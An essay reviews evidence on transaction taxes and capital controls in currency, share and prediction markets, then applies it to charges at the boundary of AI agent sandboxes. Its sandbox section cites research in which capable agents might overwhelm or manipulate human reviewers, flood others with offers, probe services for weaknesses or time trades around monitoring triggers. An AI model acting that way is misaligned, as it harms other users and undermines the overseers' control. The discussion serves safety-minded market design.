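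| Cost of the deposit (points a year) | Fall in the peso after a typical rise in the risk premium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 |
| 1.7 | 0.91 |
| 3.3 | 0.45 |
| 4.7, the highest in the period | 0.06 |

Without the deposit, a one-standard-deviation rise in the premium weakened the peso by 1.38 of its own standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much each usually varies. At the deposit's highest cost, the effect almost disappeared.

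The last row is hard to believe, because a charge on incoming money does not stop anyone from selling pesos and leaving, and the same draft shows Chilean interest rates jumping in late 1997, when the Asian crisis spread. The estimates also look implausibly precise. Some are about a hundred times as large as their margins of error, which often happens when researchers relate one slowly drifting series to another. Edwards and Rigobon report similar results using changes from one period to the next, which is somewhat reassuring, but the direction of the effect is still more credible than its size.

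Like the draft, the final version found that a tighter deposit made the peso less sensitive to outside shocks. But it also found that tightening the deposit increased the peso's overall volatility, whereas the draft had found that a higher cost slightly reduced the variance of the shadow rate. The two versions may not measure volatility in quite the same way, but the volatility result deserves less trust than the result on outside shocks because it changed sign between versions.

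A currency can react less to outside shocks and still be more volatile. In an invented example, outside shocks would typically move a price by 1% if fully transmitted, 90% of this gets through, and local events add independent moves of 0.5%. The combined movement is typically √(0.9² + 0.5²), or about 1.03%. If a wedge reduces the share getting through to 50% but drives away enough traders for local events to move the price by 1.1%, the combined movement rises to about 1.21%. The two results for Chile can therefore both be right.

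In *Understanding the ADR premium under market segmentation*, Stigler, Shah and Patnaik (2010) combined the price gaps between several Indian companies' American receipts and their Indian shares into an index, so that events at any one company would largely average out. They found that both the American and the Indian share markets influenced the index. If arbitrage kept receipts and shares fully in line, a rise on Wall Street would move both by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged. Under India's capital controls, the gap absorbed part of such shocks.

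Theory predicts that a flat charge lets most of a crash pass between markets, but neither study shows whether it does. Edwards and Rigobon's model can't test this because it assumes that the deposit blocks the same fraction of every shock, large or small.

### Does a tax drive out the right traders?

Supporters of transaction taxes often hope for a calmer market. According to Barr and Sellin, Lawrence and Victoria Summers made the best-known case for this in 1989. They distinguished bargain hunters, who buy when a share is cheap compared with what the company is worth, from trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising. Trend followers push the price further in whichever direction it is already going, as do automatic rules that sell a holding once its price has dropped by a certain amount, while bargain hunters steady it. Summers and Summers assumed that a tax would discourage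 trend followers more, leaving bargain hunters to set prices.

Some evidence suggests that trading itself moves prices. Barr and Sellin cite a 1987 study by Kenneth French and Richard Roll of a period when American share markets closed on Wednesdays. Prices moved only about half as much between Tuesday and Thursday as they did when the markets were open on Wednesday. Companies still had news on those Wednesdays, so if news alone moved prices, closing the exchange should not have made much difference. Another explanation is that traders look for less information when they can't use it that day, in which case the volatility that the closures removed was not a fault in the market.

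Opponents reply that a tax also reduces liquidity, which can make prices jump. Art and housing markets have few trades and high transaction costs, and their prices are not generally considered stable. In 1991 the economist Paul Kupiec, then at the Federal Reserve, built a model with rational investors and others who trade on mistaken beliefs, in which a transaction tax increased volatility and brought prices no closer to what the assets were worth. He saw excessive trading as a symptom of an inefficient market and concluded that a tax "cannot fix what is broken". Summers and Summers accepted that a market needs enough trading, but thought that trading beyond that point does not make it more stable.

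Adam, Marcet and colleagues (2015), in *Can a Financial Transaction Tax Prevent Stock Price Booms?*, put both arguments into one model. Its investors expect recent price rises to continue, as investors say they do in surveys, so a rise can feed on itself and become a boom. A tax makes it more expensive to act on these expectations, which in the model makes booms smaller and shorter.

In the model, a transaction tax makes stock price booms more frequent. An investor who holds slightly more or fewer shares than intended loses almost nothing by waiting, but has to pay the full tax on any trade, so many investors don't respond to small price changes. If somebody then needs to sell a few shares, the price has to move a long way before anyone buys. Investors project these larger swings in ordinary times into the future, which sometimes starts a boom. With a 4% tax, the model produces a third more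 booms than without one, and prices are more volatile overall.

Adam and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that favor the tax. Nobody in the model trades for any useful purpose, and nobody avoids the tax. However, the 4% rate is eight times Britain's rate on shares, and because prices in the model depend so heavily on recent price changes, any extra swing will naturally look dangerous.

With a tax that applied only once prices had risen above a certain level, the model could have several possible prices or none, because the cost jumped at the threshold. Spahn's surcharge on currency trades, which would grow gradually from zero, might avoid this problem.

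### Tests on real markets

Sweden changed its transaction tax several times within eight years, so it is a natural case to study. Umlauf (1993) studied Swedish share prices between 1980 and 1987 in *Transaction taxes and the behavior of the Swedish stock market* and found that volatility did not fall when the tax began or when its rate doubled. His data end before Sweden abolished the tax, so he could not check whether anything changed afterward.

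Barr and Sellin studied a longer period, using a Swedish share index from 1970 to 1995 and treasury bills from 1985 to 1994. In their model, today's volatility depends on yesterday's volatility, how surprising yesterday's price change was, and the tax rate. In daily data, a higher tax seemed to make shares more volatile and bills less volatile, and both effects were statistically significant.

Both results depended on an assumption about extreme days. Barr and Sellin had first assumed that surprises follow the normal distribution, in which very large moves almost never happen. Market returns have "fat tails", meaning that very large moves are much more common. Under a normal distribution, a few extreme days can therefore count as strong evidence about whatever tax rate applied at the time. When Barr and Sellin used a distribution with fat tails, neither effect was significant. They had already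 left out the 1987 crash and the 1992 currency crisis, so other extreme days were enough to cause the problem.

Their study does not establish that the tax had no effect, though it is sometimes taken to. By their weekly estimates for shares, a tax of 2% per completed trade would make a typical weekly price move about 9% larger. But with the model's other estimates held fixed, the margin of error runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly 40%. That range includes effects in either direction that investors would certainly notice.

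A second problem is that so much of the trading had moved to London. Arbitrage still tied the two cities' prices together, so Stockholm prices may have stayed about as volatile as before because traders who paid no tax were setting them. Barr and Sellin suggest instead that Stockholm still had enough trading for its prices not to suffer. Swedish prices alone can't show which explanation is right.

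Lindgren (1994), in *Transaction Taxes and Stock Market Volatility*, compared 14 countries using 11 years of quarterly data. He found no effect when he assumed that volatility rises or falls steadily with the tax rate. He then split the sample in half, with rates from zero to 0.34% in one group and from 0.5% to 2% in the other. Rates in the higher group increased volatility, while those in the lower group made no significant difference. This fits Summers and Summers's idea that a market can lose some trading without harm if enough remains. But countries with high taxes may differ from the others in many ways, and an effect that appears only after splitting the sample is less convincing than one found in the full sample.

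Other trading costs should affect traders much as a tax would. Adam and colleagues cite two studies of such costs among those that tend to link higher costs to higher volatility. Charles Jones and Paul Seguin studied the end of fixed brokers' commissions in the United States in 1975 and found that volatility declined as trading became cheaper. Harald Hau (2006) used a Paris exchange rule that made high-priced shares trade in larger price steps, which raised the cost of trading them. A 20% increase in costs was associated with an increase of more than 30% in a share's hourly price range. Hau could compare shares with higher and lower costs on the same exchange at the same time, so market-wide changes in sentiment can't explain his result. It is among the best evidence against the idea that trading costs reduce volatility, but it concerns movements within an hour, and a tax might affect weekly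 or yearly swings differently.

### The French and Italian taxes

France's 2012 tax allowed a similar comparison because it applied only to French companies worth more than a billion euros, while smaller French companies and some foreign ones traded untaxed on the same exchange. In *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity and volatility* (2016), Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Olena Havrylchyk compared how the two groups changed after the tax began. Trading in the taxed shares fell, but they found no significant effect on volatility or on how far a trade of a given size moved the price.

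Other studies of the same events had less favourable findings. According to Adam and colleagues, Coelho found higher volatility and fewer shares on offer near the current price, as did Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann in a study of France. Colliard and Hoffmann also found that long-term investors came to hold more of the taxed shares and short-term investors fewer. Supporters of such taxes hope for this shift, but it did not improve how the market worked.

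The studies' results probably differ partly because they use different comparison companies and measures of volatility. The French tax is also a weak test of the theory because it applies only to an investor's net purchases at the end of each day. A program that buys and sells the same share a hundred times in a day owes nothing, so the fastest traders, whom most people have in mind when they call for a tax, did not have to pay it.

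### Two markets in a laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid several of these problems, because the researcher sets the tax and knows what the asset is worth. Michael Hanke, Jürgen Huber, Michael Kirchler and Matthias Sutter, in *The economic consequences of a Tobin tax* (2010), had volunteers trade currency in two markets, with a tax in neither, one or both, depending on the session. When they taxed only one market, trading moved to the other, as it had from Stockholm to London, and prices in the taxed market became less accurate. The effect on volatility depended on the size of the taxed market relative to the untaxed one.

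*Market microstructure matters when imposing a Tobin tax* (2011), by Kirchler, Huber and Daniel Kleinlercher, compares markets where traders deal only with each other to markets that also have market makers, dealers who always quote both a buying and a selling price. A tax on only one of two markets increased volatility in the taxed market when there were no market makers, but reduced it when there were. Taxing both markets did not change volatility in either setting.

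This result helps explain why the theories disagree. If a dealer stands ready to trade at any time, sellers can still find buyers after short-term traders leave, so the outcome Summers and Summers predicted can occur. If traders rely on each other, Kupiec's concern is more realistic. The result also suggests why studies of real exchanges reach different answers, since exchanges vary in how much they depend on dealers.

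In *The effectiveness of Keynes-Tobin transaction taxes when heterogeneous agents can trade in different markets* (2006), Frank Westerhoff and Roberto Dieci simulated traders who can choose between two markets or stay out of both. Some traders follow trends, others expect prices to return to their proper value, and all switch to whatever has recently been profitable. When only one market was taxed, speculators left it and it became calmer, but the other market could become less stable. When both were taxed, both became calmer. A government acting alone could therefore calm its own market at its neighbour's expense, which would give the neighbour a reason to introduce a tax too.

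That model assumes that an order of a given size always moves the price by the same amount, however few people are trading, which leaves out the main objection to the tax. *Some effects of transaction taxes under different microstructures* (2009), by Westerhoff and Paolo Pellizzari, drops this assumption. Where traders dealt directly with each other, the tax reduced the number of orders, so each remaining order moved the price further and the tax was unlikely to stabilise the market. Where specialist dealers supplied plenty of liquidity, the tax could reduce volatility by driving out speculators. The agreement with the laboratory results is encouraging because the methods are so different. Still, the laboratory volunteers traded for small sums over short sessions, and the simulated traders follow rules the researchers chose.

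The evidence is strongest that transaction taxes and conversion costs create price gaps between markets. These gaps appear in many countries and in the direction that theory predicts. In Brazil, the gap for shares stayed close to the tax rate or below it and shrank when the tax ended. These charges are also reasonably likely to weaken the transmission of ordinary shocks, but the evidence comes mainly from Chile and from one pair of economists, and no study has shown that they limit the spread of a crash. There is no good evidence that they reduce volatility in real markets. Most tests find no effect or an increase, and an increase is most likely when the charge is high, an untaxed market is nearby and no dealer is obliged to keep trading.

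## Charges at the boundary of an AI agent sandbox

For markets among AI agents, charges of this kind are still mostly proposals. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues) suggests that people might exchange the separate agent currency for ordinary money. A company could buy the currency to secure a budget for computing time, or sell it to secure one for acting in the real world. The paper calls for rules, possibly with human oversight, to keep this exchange from undoing the separation.

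A human reviewer who needs a minute to approve an exchange can approve 480 in an eight-hour day, and agents could request that many in a second. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) accept in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a follow-up by much the same team, that a highly capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate its human reviewers. A percentage charge can be applied without a reviewer, and the total charged grows with the volume of trade.

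The follow-up paper also draws on Tobin. Because agents can act at almost no cost, an agent might flood others with offers until one gives in, query a service constantly or probe it for weaknesses, and enough such traffic could set off a flash crash. The researchers suggest very small taxes on transactions between agents, though they warn that this is "not without risks or downsides". When trading becomes dangerously fast or volatile, the system would automatically raise transaction costs for the agents or sub-markets involved and, in the worst case, pause all non-essential activity. Agents would also pay for harm to others. For example, an agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, which makes everyone's searches worse, but little for adding something new.

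A tax on trading inside the market has a different effect from a charge for taking money out. Suppose agents pay a tenth of a cent for every offer or sale. An agent that sends 50,000 trial offers owes $50, which may well stop it. A trader who rents 1,000 hours of chip time outside for $2,740 and sells them to agents in ten deals owes one cent, so the agents' price stays as close to the cloud price as before. If the only charge is instead 2% on changing credits into dollars, the agent sending trial offers owes nothing, because it never converts its credits. The trader owes $56 on sales of 2,800 credits, so the two prices can drift apart. A percentage tax on every sale would affect the trader too, but a rate of 0.01% would allow a gap of only about 0.01%.

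Raising transaction costs under stress has the same limit. It could slow a crash among the agents, but it would not slow the conversion of credits into dollars unless the gate also raised its charge. As with Spahn's surcharge on currency trades, agents that know what triggers the higher cost can trade just before it starts. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends hiding the monitoring system from agents for a similar reason, but agents that cannot predict their costs will probably quote worse prices even on quiet days, as Stotsky expected currency dealers to do.

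### Three gates for computing credits

How much a charge at the boundary holds back depends on its form. The gates, prices and sums of money in the following example are invented. One credit is worth a dollar, and a block of computing time costs 100 credits among the agents and $100 outside. Then a chip shortage raises the outside price. Traders change dollars into credits, buy blocks from the agents and resell them outside for dollars. Every thousand blocks they buy raises the agents' price by one credit, while the outside market is too large for their sales to matter. The operator could build any of three gates:

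- A flat gate keeps 2% of every conversion, in either direction.
- A deposit gate holds 30 cents of each incoming dollar for 30 days without interest, and gives credits for the other 70 cents.
- A rising gate starts each day at zero and adds one percentage point for every $100,000 of net flow that day.

| Outside price rises from $100 to | Flat gate: agents' price (share of the rise) | Deposit gate, traders can borrow | Deposit gate, traders have only $200,000 | Rising gate, first day |
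|---|---|---|---|---|
| $101 | 100 (0%) | 100.8 (82%) | 100.8 (82%) | 100.5 (50%) |
| $105 | 102.9 (58%) | 104.8 (96%) | 104.8 (96%) | 102.5 (49%) |
| $130 | 127.4 (91%) | 129.8 (99%) | 110 (33%) | 113.6 (45%) |

The flat gate and the rising gate behave much as they did when the outside price fell. Nearly all of a shock arrives within a week because the rising fee returns to zero every night.

The deposit gate seems to cost a trader almost nothing. At an interest rate of 5%, a trader who deposits 30 cents for 30 days gives up about 0.12 cents of interest, which is 0.18% of the 70 cents that the trader puts to use. A trader who can borrow at 5% therefore moves the agents' price almost all the way to the outside price. Chile's deposit cost far more because it lasted a year.

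The gate is a bigger problem for a trader who cannot borrow, because each trip locks up 30% of the money that goes in. A trader who reinvests everything and only breaks even has 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the original money free after ten trips. A person might need months to make ten trips, but a program could finish them in a minute and would then have to wait about a month for the locked money to be released.

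Profits only partly ease this. Suppose all the traders together have $200,000 and the outside price rises to $130. By reusing this money many times, they buy 10,000 blocks for $1.05 million and sell them for $1.3 million. The operator then holds $450,000 in deposits, which is the traders' original $200,000 plus their entire $250,000 profit. The traders have nothing left to trade with, so the agents' price stops at 110. When the deposits come back a month later, the same traders can push it to about 122.

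The operator does not control how much money traders have, and it would struggle to keep them from borrowing. A deposit that the operator will repay in 30 days is good security for a loan. The operator could forbid traders from pledging it, but a large firm can borrow without pledging anything, so the gate would mostly hold back small traders.

If the operator opened all three gates at once, traders would use the cheapest one available, so adding a strict gate next to a loose one would give no extra protection. For the two smaller shocks, the cheapest is the deposit gate, with or without borrowing. For the 30% shock, traders with only $200,000 would use up the deposit gate and the cheap part of the rising gate, then pay 2% at the flat gate until the agents' price reached 127.4.

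Like Chile's, this deposit does not slow withdrawals. The operator could instead hold back 30% of each withdrawal for 30 days, so $7 million of a $10 million withdrawal would leave at once and $3 million a month later. But people who expect credits to lose 30% of their value will accept that delay, because it costs them only about 0.12% in lost interest.

### Polymarket's fee on fast bets

The closest live evidence comes from prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 50 cents means traders put the chance at about 50%. On Polymarket, one of the largest, people can bet on whether Bitcoin will be higher at the end of a 15-minute window than at its start. The right price for such a share depends on Bitcoin's price on exchanges such as Binance, so whenever Bitcoin jumps there, Polymarket's quotes are briefly out of date.

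In January 2026 Polymarket started charging a fee on these 15-minute markets. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, described the fee as a measure against bots that bought shares at outdated prices and sold them moments later. The fee was highest at even odds, where these bots were most active, and she wrote that it would make their strategy unprofitable at scale.

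Polymarket's own notice, *Maker Rebates Program*, gives the aim as deeper markets with smaller gaps between buying and selling prices, and does not mention bots. Only takers, who accept an offer already on display, pay the fee. Polymarket passes part of it to makers, who post those offers. At even odds the fee was 1.56%, or 78 cents on 100 shares that cost $50. Chepkova gave 3.15%, which is close to the combined fee for buying and then selling.

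The shape of the fee does not establish its purpose. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) gives the fee at Kalshi, a rival exchange regulated in the United States, as 0.07 × the number of contracts × p × (1 − p), where p is the price. That fee also peaks at 50 cents. Exchanges may charge most where the outcome is least certain.

The fee could not have blocked much arbitrage. If Bitcoin typically moves 2.5% in a day, it typically moves about 0.26% in 15 minutes. At the start of a window, a rise of 0.005% makes an "up" share worth about 0.8 cents more, which covers the fee on buying it. A jump of 0.05% raises the share's value from 50 cents to about 58. Such jumps are common. Young (2026), in *OpenMarket*, recorded Polymarket and Binance prices between February and May 2026 and found 15,148 cases in which Bitcoin moved at least 0.05% within a second.

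Bots kept trading on Polymarket after the fee began. Armani (2026), in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, classified takers by how often and at what hours they traded. From mid-February to mid-March, bots accounted for 62% of the volume in 15-minute markets and 55% in the newer 5-minute ones. In the 5-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, while 43,898 casual users made 166,000. Armani did not measure the bots' share before the fee, so it may have been higher then.

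Trading in Polymarket's 15-minute markets fell by 45% in one week in February, from $260 million to $143 million, after the 5-minute markets opened. Polymarket charged fees on the 5-minute markets too, so traders apparently moved because they preferred the shorter bets, whereas Sweden's bond traders moved to untaxed contracts. In the 83 days to 30 March, the exchange collected $23.7 million in fees and passed 20–25% of that on to makers.

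Polymarket later raised the rate and extended it to sports, politics and other subjects. Under the schedule in place until 20 November 2026, when Polymarket announced changes, a taker paid $1.75 on 100 Bitcoin shares at 50 cents, or 3.5%. Makers paid nothing, and Polymarket did not charge for deposits or withdrawals. So the fee taxed trades inside the venue, not transfers across its boundary. The rebates also paid makers to keep their quotes close to the right price. Polymarket wanted its prices to follow Bitcoin closely rather than be insulated from it, and it needed both the taker fee and the maker subsidy to achieve that.

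The fee on a nearly certain bet is tiny, but it can still matter to someone who plans to hold the share only briefly. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) calculates a taker fee of about 0.04 cents on a political contract priced at 99 cents. That is negligible over a year, but if the contract pays out the next day, it is equivalent to about 15% a year. Tobin's arithmetic shows the same pattern for short stays in a foreign currency.

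### Prices that cross without a trade

A charge on conversion works by making arbitrage unprofitable, but outside prices can also enter a market without arbitrage, because anyone who posts offers can copy a price from elsewhere. Young matched 4,272 of the large Bitcoin moves to a change in Polymarket's quotes in the same direction within two seconds, and half of those changes came within 347 milliseconds. A quote can change because its maker rewrote it or because a bot traded against it, and the measurement covers both. But makers can rewrite quotes without paying the fee, however high the operator sets it.

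Young collected the data to trade on such delays, but none of the trading strategies made money after fees and the gap between buying and selling prices. In a simulation with a 1% fee, the average attempted trade lost about 12% of the amount at stake. The forecasting model was another obstacle because it was slightly less accurate than the odds Polymarket already displayed, and the price had mostly adjusted by the time the program acted.

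Sellers of computing time inside a sandbox can choose whether to copy the outside price, whereas a market maker in a share that pays out according to the Bitcoin price would quickly lose money by ignoring Bitcoin. Suppose the exit charge is 2% and the cloud price of a chip rises by 1%, from $2.74 to $2.77 an hour. Arbitrage is not profitable, but the agents' price still rises by 1% if every selling agent checks the cloud price each minute and matches it. If the agents' own demand has not changed, however, some hours will go unsold at $2.77, and a seller who stays at $2.74 will win customers. Copying should therefore matter most in thin markets, where sellers have little other information to help them set prices.

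Whether agents would copy outside prices depends on how they trade. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market with one asset, in which traders built on large language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. For all three families of models, the price stayed closer to the asset's real value as more traders were replaced. Almost any trader who responds to value would do better than one who trades at random, so the result is weak evidence of how these agents compare with people. But it suggests that agents who take an outside price as the true value would pull the inside price towards it.

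An operator can also import prices deliberately. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) describes a test exchange for agents on which Bitcoin, ether and a third cryptocurrency follow a feed of outside prices that the agents' orders cannot move. The agents can also create tokens, whose prices depend entirely on trading within the exchange. Every outside shock to the three cryptocurrencies' prices reaches the exchange, but trading there has no effect on outside prices. A conversion charge would not change that.

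The effects of trading on that test exchange stay inside it because the agents cannot trade elsewhere. Traders who can act in both places may move an outside price to profit from a contract that depends on it. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket's 5-minute Bitcoin contract, which opened on 12 February 2026 and paid out according to the price of Bitcoin at a single moment. A trader who held "up" shares could buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to raise the price enough for the shares to pay out. In a typical window, about 105,000 one-dollar shares traded on Polymarket, compared with $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Yet after the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the final ten seconds rose by about 50%, and the price partly reversed soon afterwards.

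Dai and colleagues marked the tenth of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as probably manipulated. A side with a 90–100% chance just before the end lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time in marked windows where the last-second trading ran against it. They attributed $8.2 million of profit to 821 accounts out of about 243,000, and small traders bore most of the losses. Polymarket's fee was in force during this period, and the manipulators made money despite paying it.

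Changing the contract worked much better than charging fees on it. From 14 August, Polymarket paid out on the average price over the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds moved the result only about a sixth as much. Dai and colleagues found that the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared. In the marked windows, 921 accounts made $7.4 million over the 79 days before the new rule and $8,000 over the 79 days after it. Dai and colleagues had picked these accounts for their profits, so some decline was likely anyway, but the change on Binance does not depend on that choice.

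An operator who wants to keep a sandbox from affecting outside prices should restrict contracts that track those prices, or at least have the contracts pay out based on an average of them.

### Cheaper gates, barter and the ledger

Traders can avoid the charge at a gate by moving value another way, so, as with any currency spread, the cheapest route determines what they actually pay. For example, they could use a second company that exchanges credits for less. A program can check every gate before every trade, so customers would leave much faster than the American institutions that took several years to move their Swedish share trading abroad.

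The second company may not even need a gate. Suppose one firm has credits and wants dollars, and another has dollars and wants credits. The first firm's agent sends 1,000 credits to the second firm's agent, and the second firm pays $1,000 into the first firm's bank account. Neither firm converts anything. The main difficulty has always been finding a partner who wants the opposite trade at the same time, and software makes that search easy.

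Barter uses no credits. An agent could trade a day of computing time for access to a customer database that another agent's owner bought outside the sandbox. Barter is rare among people because each side must want what the other has. But an agent that can contact thousands of others can find a match, or arrange a circle of five swaps in which everyone gets something useful.

There is some evidence that the difficulty of finding arbitrage opportunities now helps keep prices apart, much as a charge would. Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, looked for contracts whose prices contradicted each other, such as a team being likelier to win a tournament than to reach its final. They used software to find 1.9 million logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts. A simulated trader who took every opportunity earned 3.5% a week after fees. The price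 gaps lasted longer, and attracted fewer traders, where the relations were harder to find or the trades more expensive to carry out. As agents make searching easier, deliberate charges will account for more of the remaining price gaps, and avoiding those charges will account for more of what traders can gain.

A sandbox operator has one advantage over a government because it can record every credit. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a ledger whose entries nobody can alter, and an identity for each agent that can be traced to a verified legal owner. It also suggests searching the ledger for circular payments and requiring agents to put down a deposit that they lose if they break the rules.

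| Way round the charge | What fast software changes | What a ledger of every credit shows |
|---|---|---|
| A cheaper gate | Traders compare gates before every trade | Credits leaving through that gate, if it is on the same ledger |
| Credits inside for dollars outside | Finding a partner becomes cheap | Payments with no service in return |
| Barter | Agents can search thousands of partners | Nothing, unless it also records services |
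| Contracts that copy an outside price | Agents can create and trade them quickly | The contracts and their payouts, if they pay in credits |
| Copying an outside price | Copying costs almost nothing | Nothing, because no credits move |

A ledger that ties accounts to their owners helps most against private conversions. Someone who runs them as a business will stand out because they receive credits from many strangers and send them on without selling anything. But two firms that already trade with each other can hide a single conversion by overpaying for a real service, much as Belgian exporters could misstate their invoices.

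Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of every Polymarket account because the trades are recorded on a public blockchain, and the accounts they identified made up about one in 300 of the total. But they could not see who had bought Bitcoin on Binance in the last ten seconds, and making a profit does not prove intent to manipulate. A sandbox operator who sees only the half of a trade that happens inside the sandbox has the same difficulty.

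### Taxes on tokens

Another 2026 proposal would tax the work AI systems do rather than the movement of money. AI models process and generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most providers charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper, argue for adding a tax to that bill, so a 10% rate on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. Their aim is to protect government revenue rather than to separate markets, because that revenue depends heavily on taxing wages and AI could replace many workers.

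The state would collect the tax where the customer is, so a provider could not avoid it by running its models in a low-tax country. This is closer to Britain's tax on registering a new shareholder than to Sweden's tax on using a Swedish broker. The company that owns the computers would check how many tokens the provider had sold. If it could not, it would apply an average rate for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, so for now enforcement would depend on inspections, which companies are likely to resist.

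The proposed token tax would apply only to final use. A business that buys tokens to provide a service to other businesses would owe nothing, and presumably neither would most agents that hire one another. This avoids taxing the same work again at every step, which was Spahn's worry about chains of currency dealers. But it also creates a boundary between business and consumer prices. With a 10% tax, a business pays $1 for tokens that cost a consumer $1.10, so anyone who can buy as a business and pass the tokens on to consumers saves about 9%. The tax would then act as a charge at the edge of the agent economy, five times as high as the 2% in the earlier example, and people would have a correspondingly stronger reason to get around it.

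The largest loophole is self-hosting. A company can download an open model and run it on its own chips, which leaves no bill for the state to tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest a registry of advanced chips, which would need many countries to cooperate. A charge on converting credits would also miss these companies if their agents stayed out of the sandbox.

### Costs to users and to prices

A strong boundary can trap instability inside the sandbox. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets in which 20 agents running the same model traded a share with a constant value of 14 units. They tested 14 models and also ran some markets that mixed two of them. The agents tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and they acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. Bubbles formed without an outside shock. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that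 markets with several different models could also swing widely without one, and that agents good at earning a profit sometimes made the swings worse.

These experiments are a reason to protect the outside economy from the agents, but also a reason not to keep outsiders away. Suppose a bubble lifts the agents' price of a block to 130 while it still costs $100 outside. Under the flat gate, outside sellers bring in blocks until the price falls to about 102. Under the rising gate, roughly half of the bubble remains after the first day because the charge slows the outsiders with the best reason to sell.

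Ouyang and Sui found that bubbles became much smaller when they instructed the agents to avoid particular biases, and larger when they gave the opposite instructions. This remedy does not need a boundary, but an operator could use it only if it wrote the agents' instructions. In an open market each owner writes their own, and an owner who profits from chasing prices has no reason to stop.

A charge also costs ordinary users money, and the amount depends on where it applies. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that payment companies often charge at least 30 cents per transaction, which makes payments below a dollar impractical. If a gate had a minimum fee like that, an agent buying a piece of data for 5 cents would pay six times the price in fees. The owner can avoid most of this by changing $100 into credits once, for a 0.3% fee, and letting the agent make 2,000 small purchases inside the sandbox.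 A percentage charge with no minimum also works for tiny sums, since Polymarket already calculates its fee to a thousandth of a cent.

Agents cannot avoid a tax on every transaction inside the market in this way. If a dollar passes through a chain of 20 agents, each hiring the next, a tax of 0.1% on every payment takes about 2% of it. The tax would also penalise caution, since an agent that pays three others to check its work would owe it three more times than one that checks nothing. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safety checks make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. A transaction tax would add to that disadvantage unless the operator exempted the checks, which would give agents a reason to label other work as checks.

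If many companies accept the same credits, they would also need to agree on the rules, because any one of them could drop the charge and win the others' customers. A single company could set a charge alone on credits that buy only its own computing time, just as Linden Lab set its own fees on the Linden dollar. Polymarket could introduce its fee alone because it controls the only place where its own contracts trade.

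Governments could require a charge, but they have the same problem with each other. Irwin and colleagues expect the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, to resist taxes that smaller countries propose, and note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services. They propose a coalition of willing countries and point to the European Union, which was large enough to pass its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition.

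A coalition of operators would not need every company to join. Its members could refuse credits that had passed through an uncharged gate, just as British companies refuse to register an untaxed share transfer. A shared ledger would let them check. Credits that had never passed through an uncharged gate would then be worth more than the others. If the members sold most of the computing time that agents want, the price difference could approach the charge, and using an uncharged gate would save little. The charge would fail if they sold only a small part of it, because agents would accept both kinds of credit at the same price.
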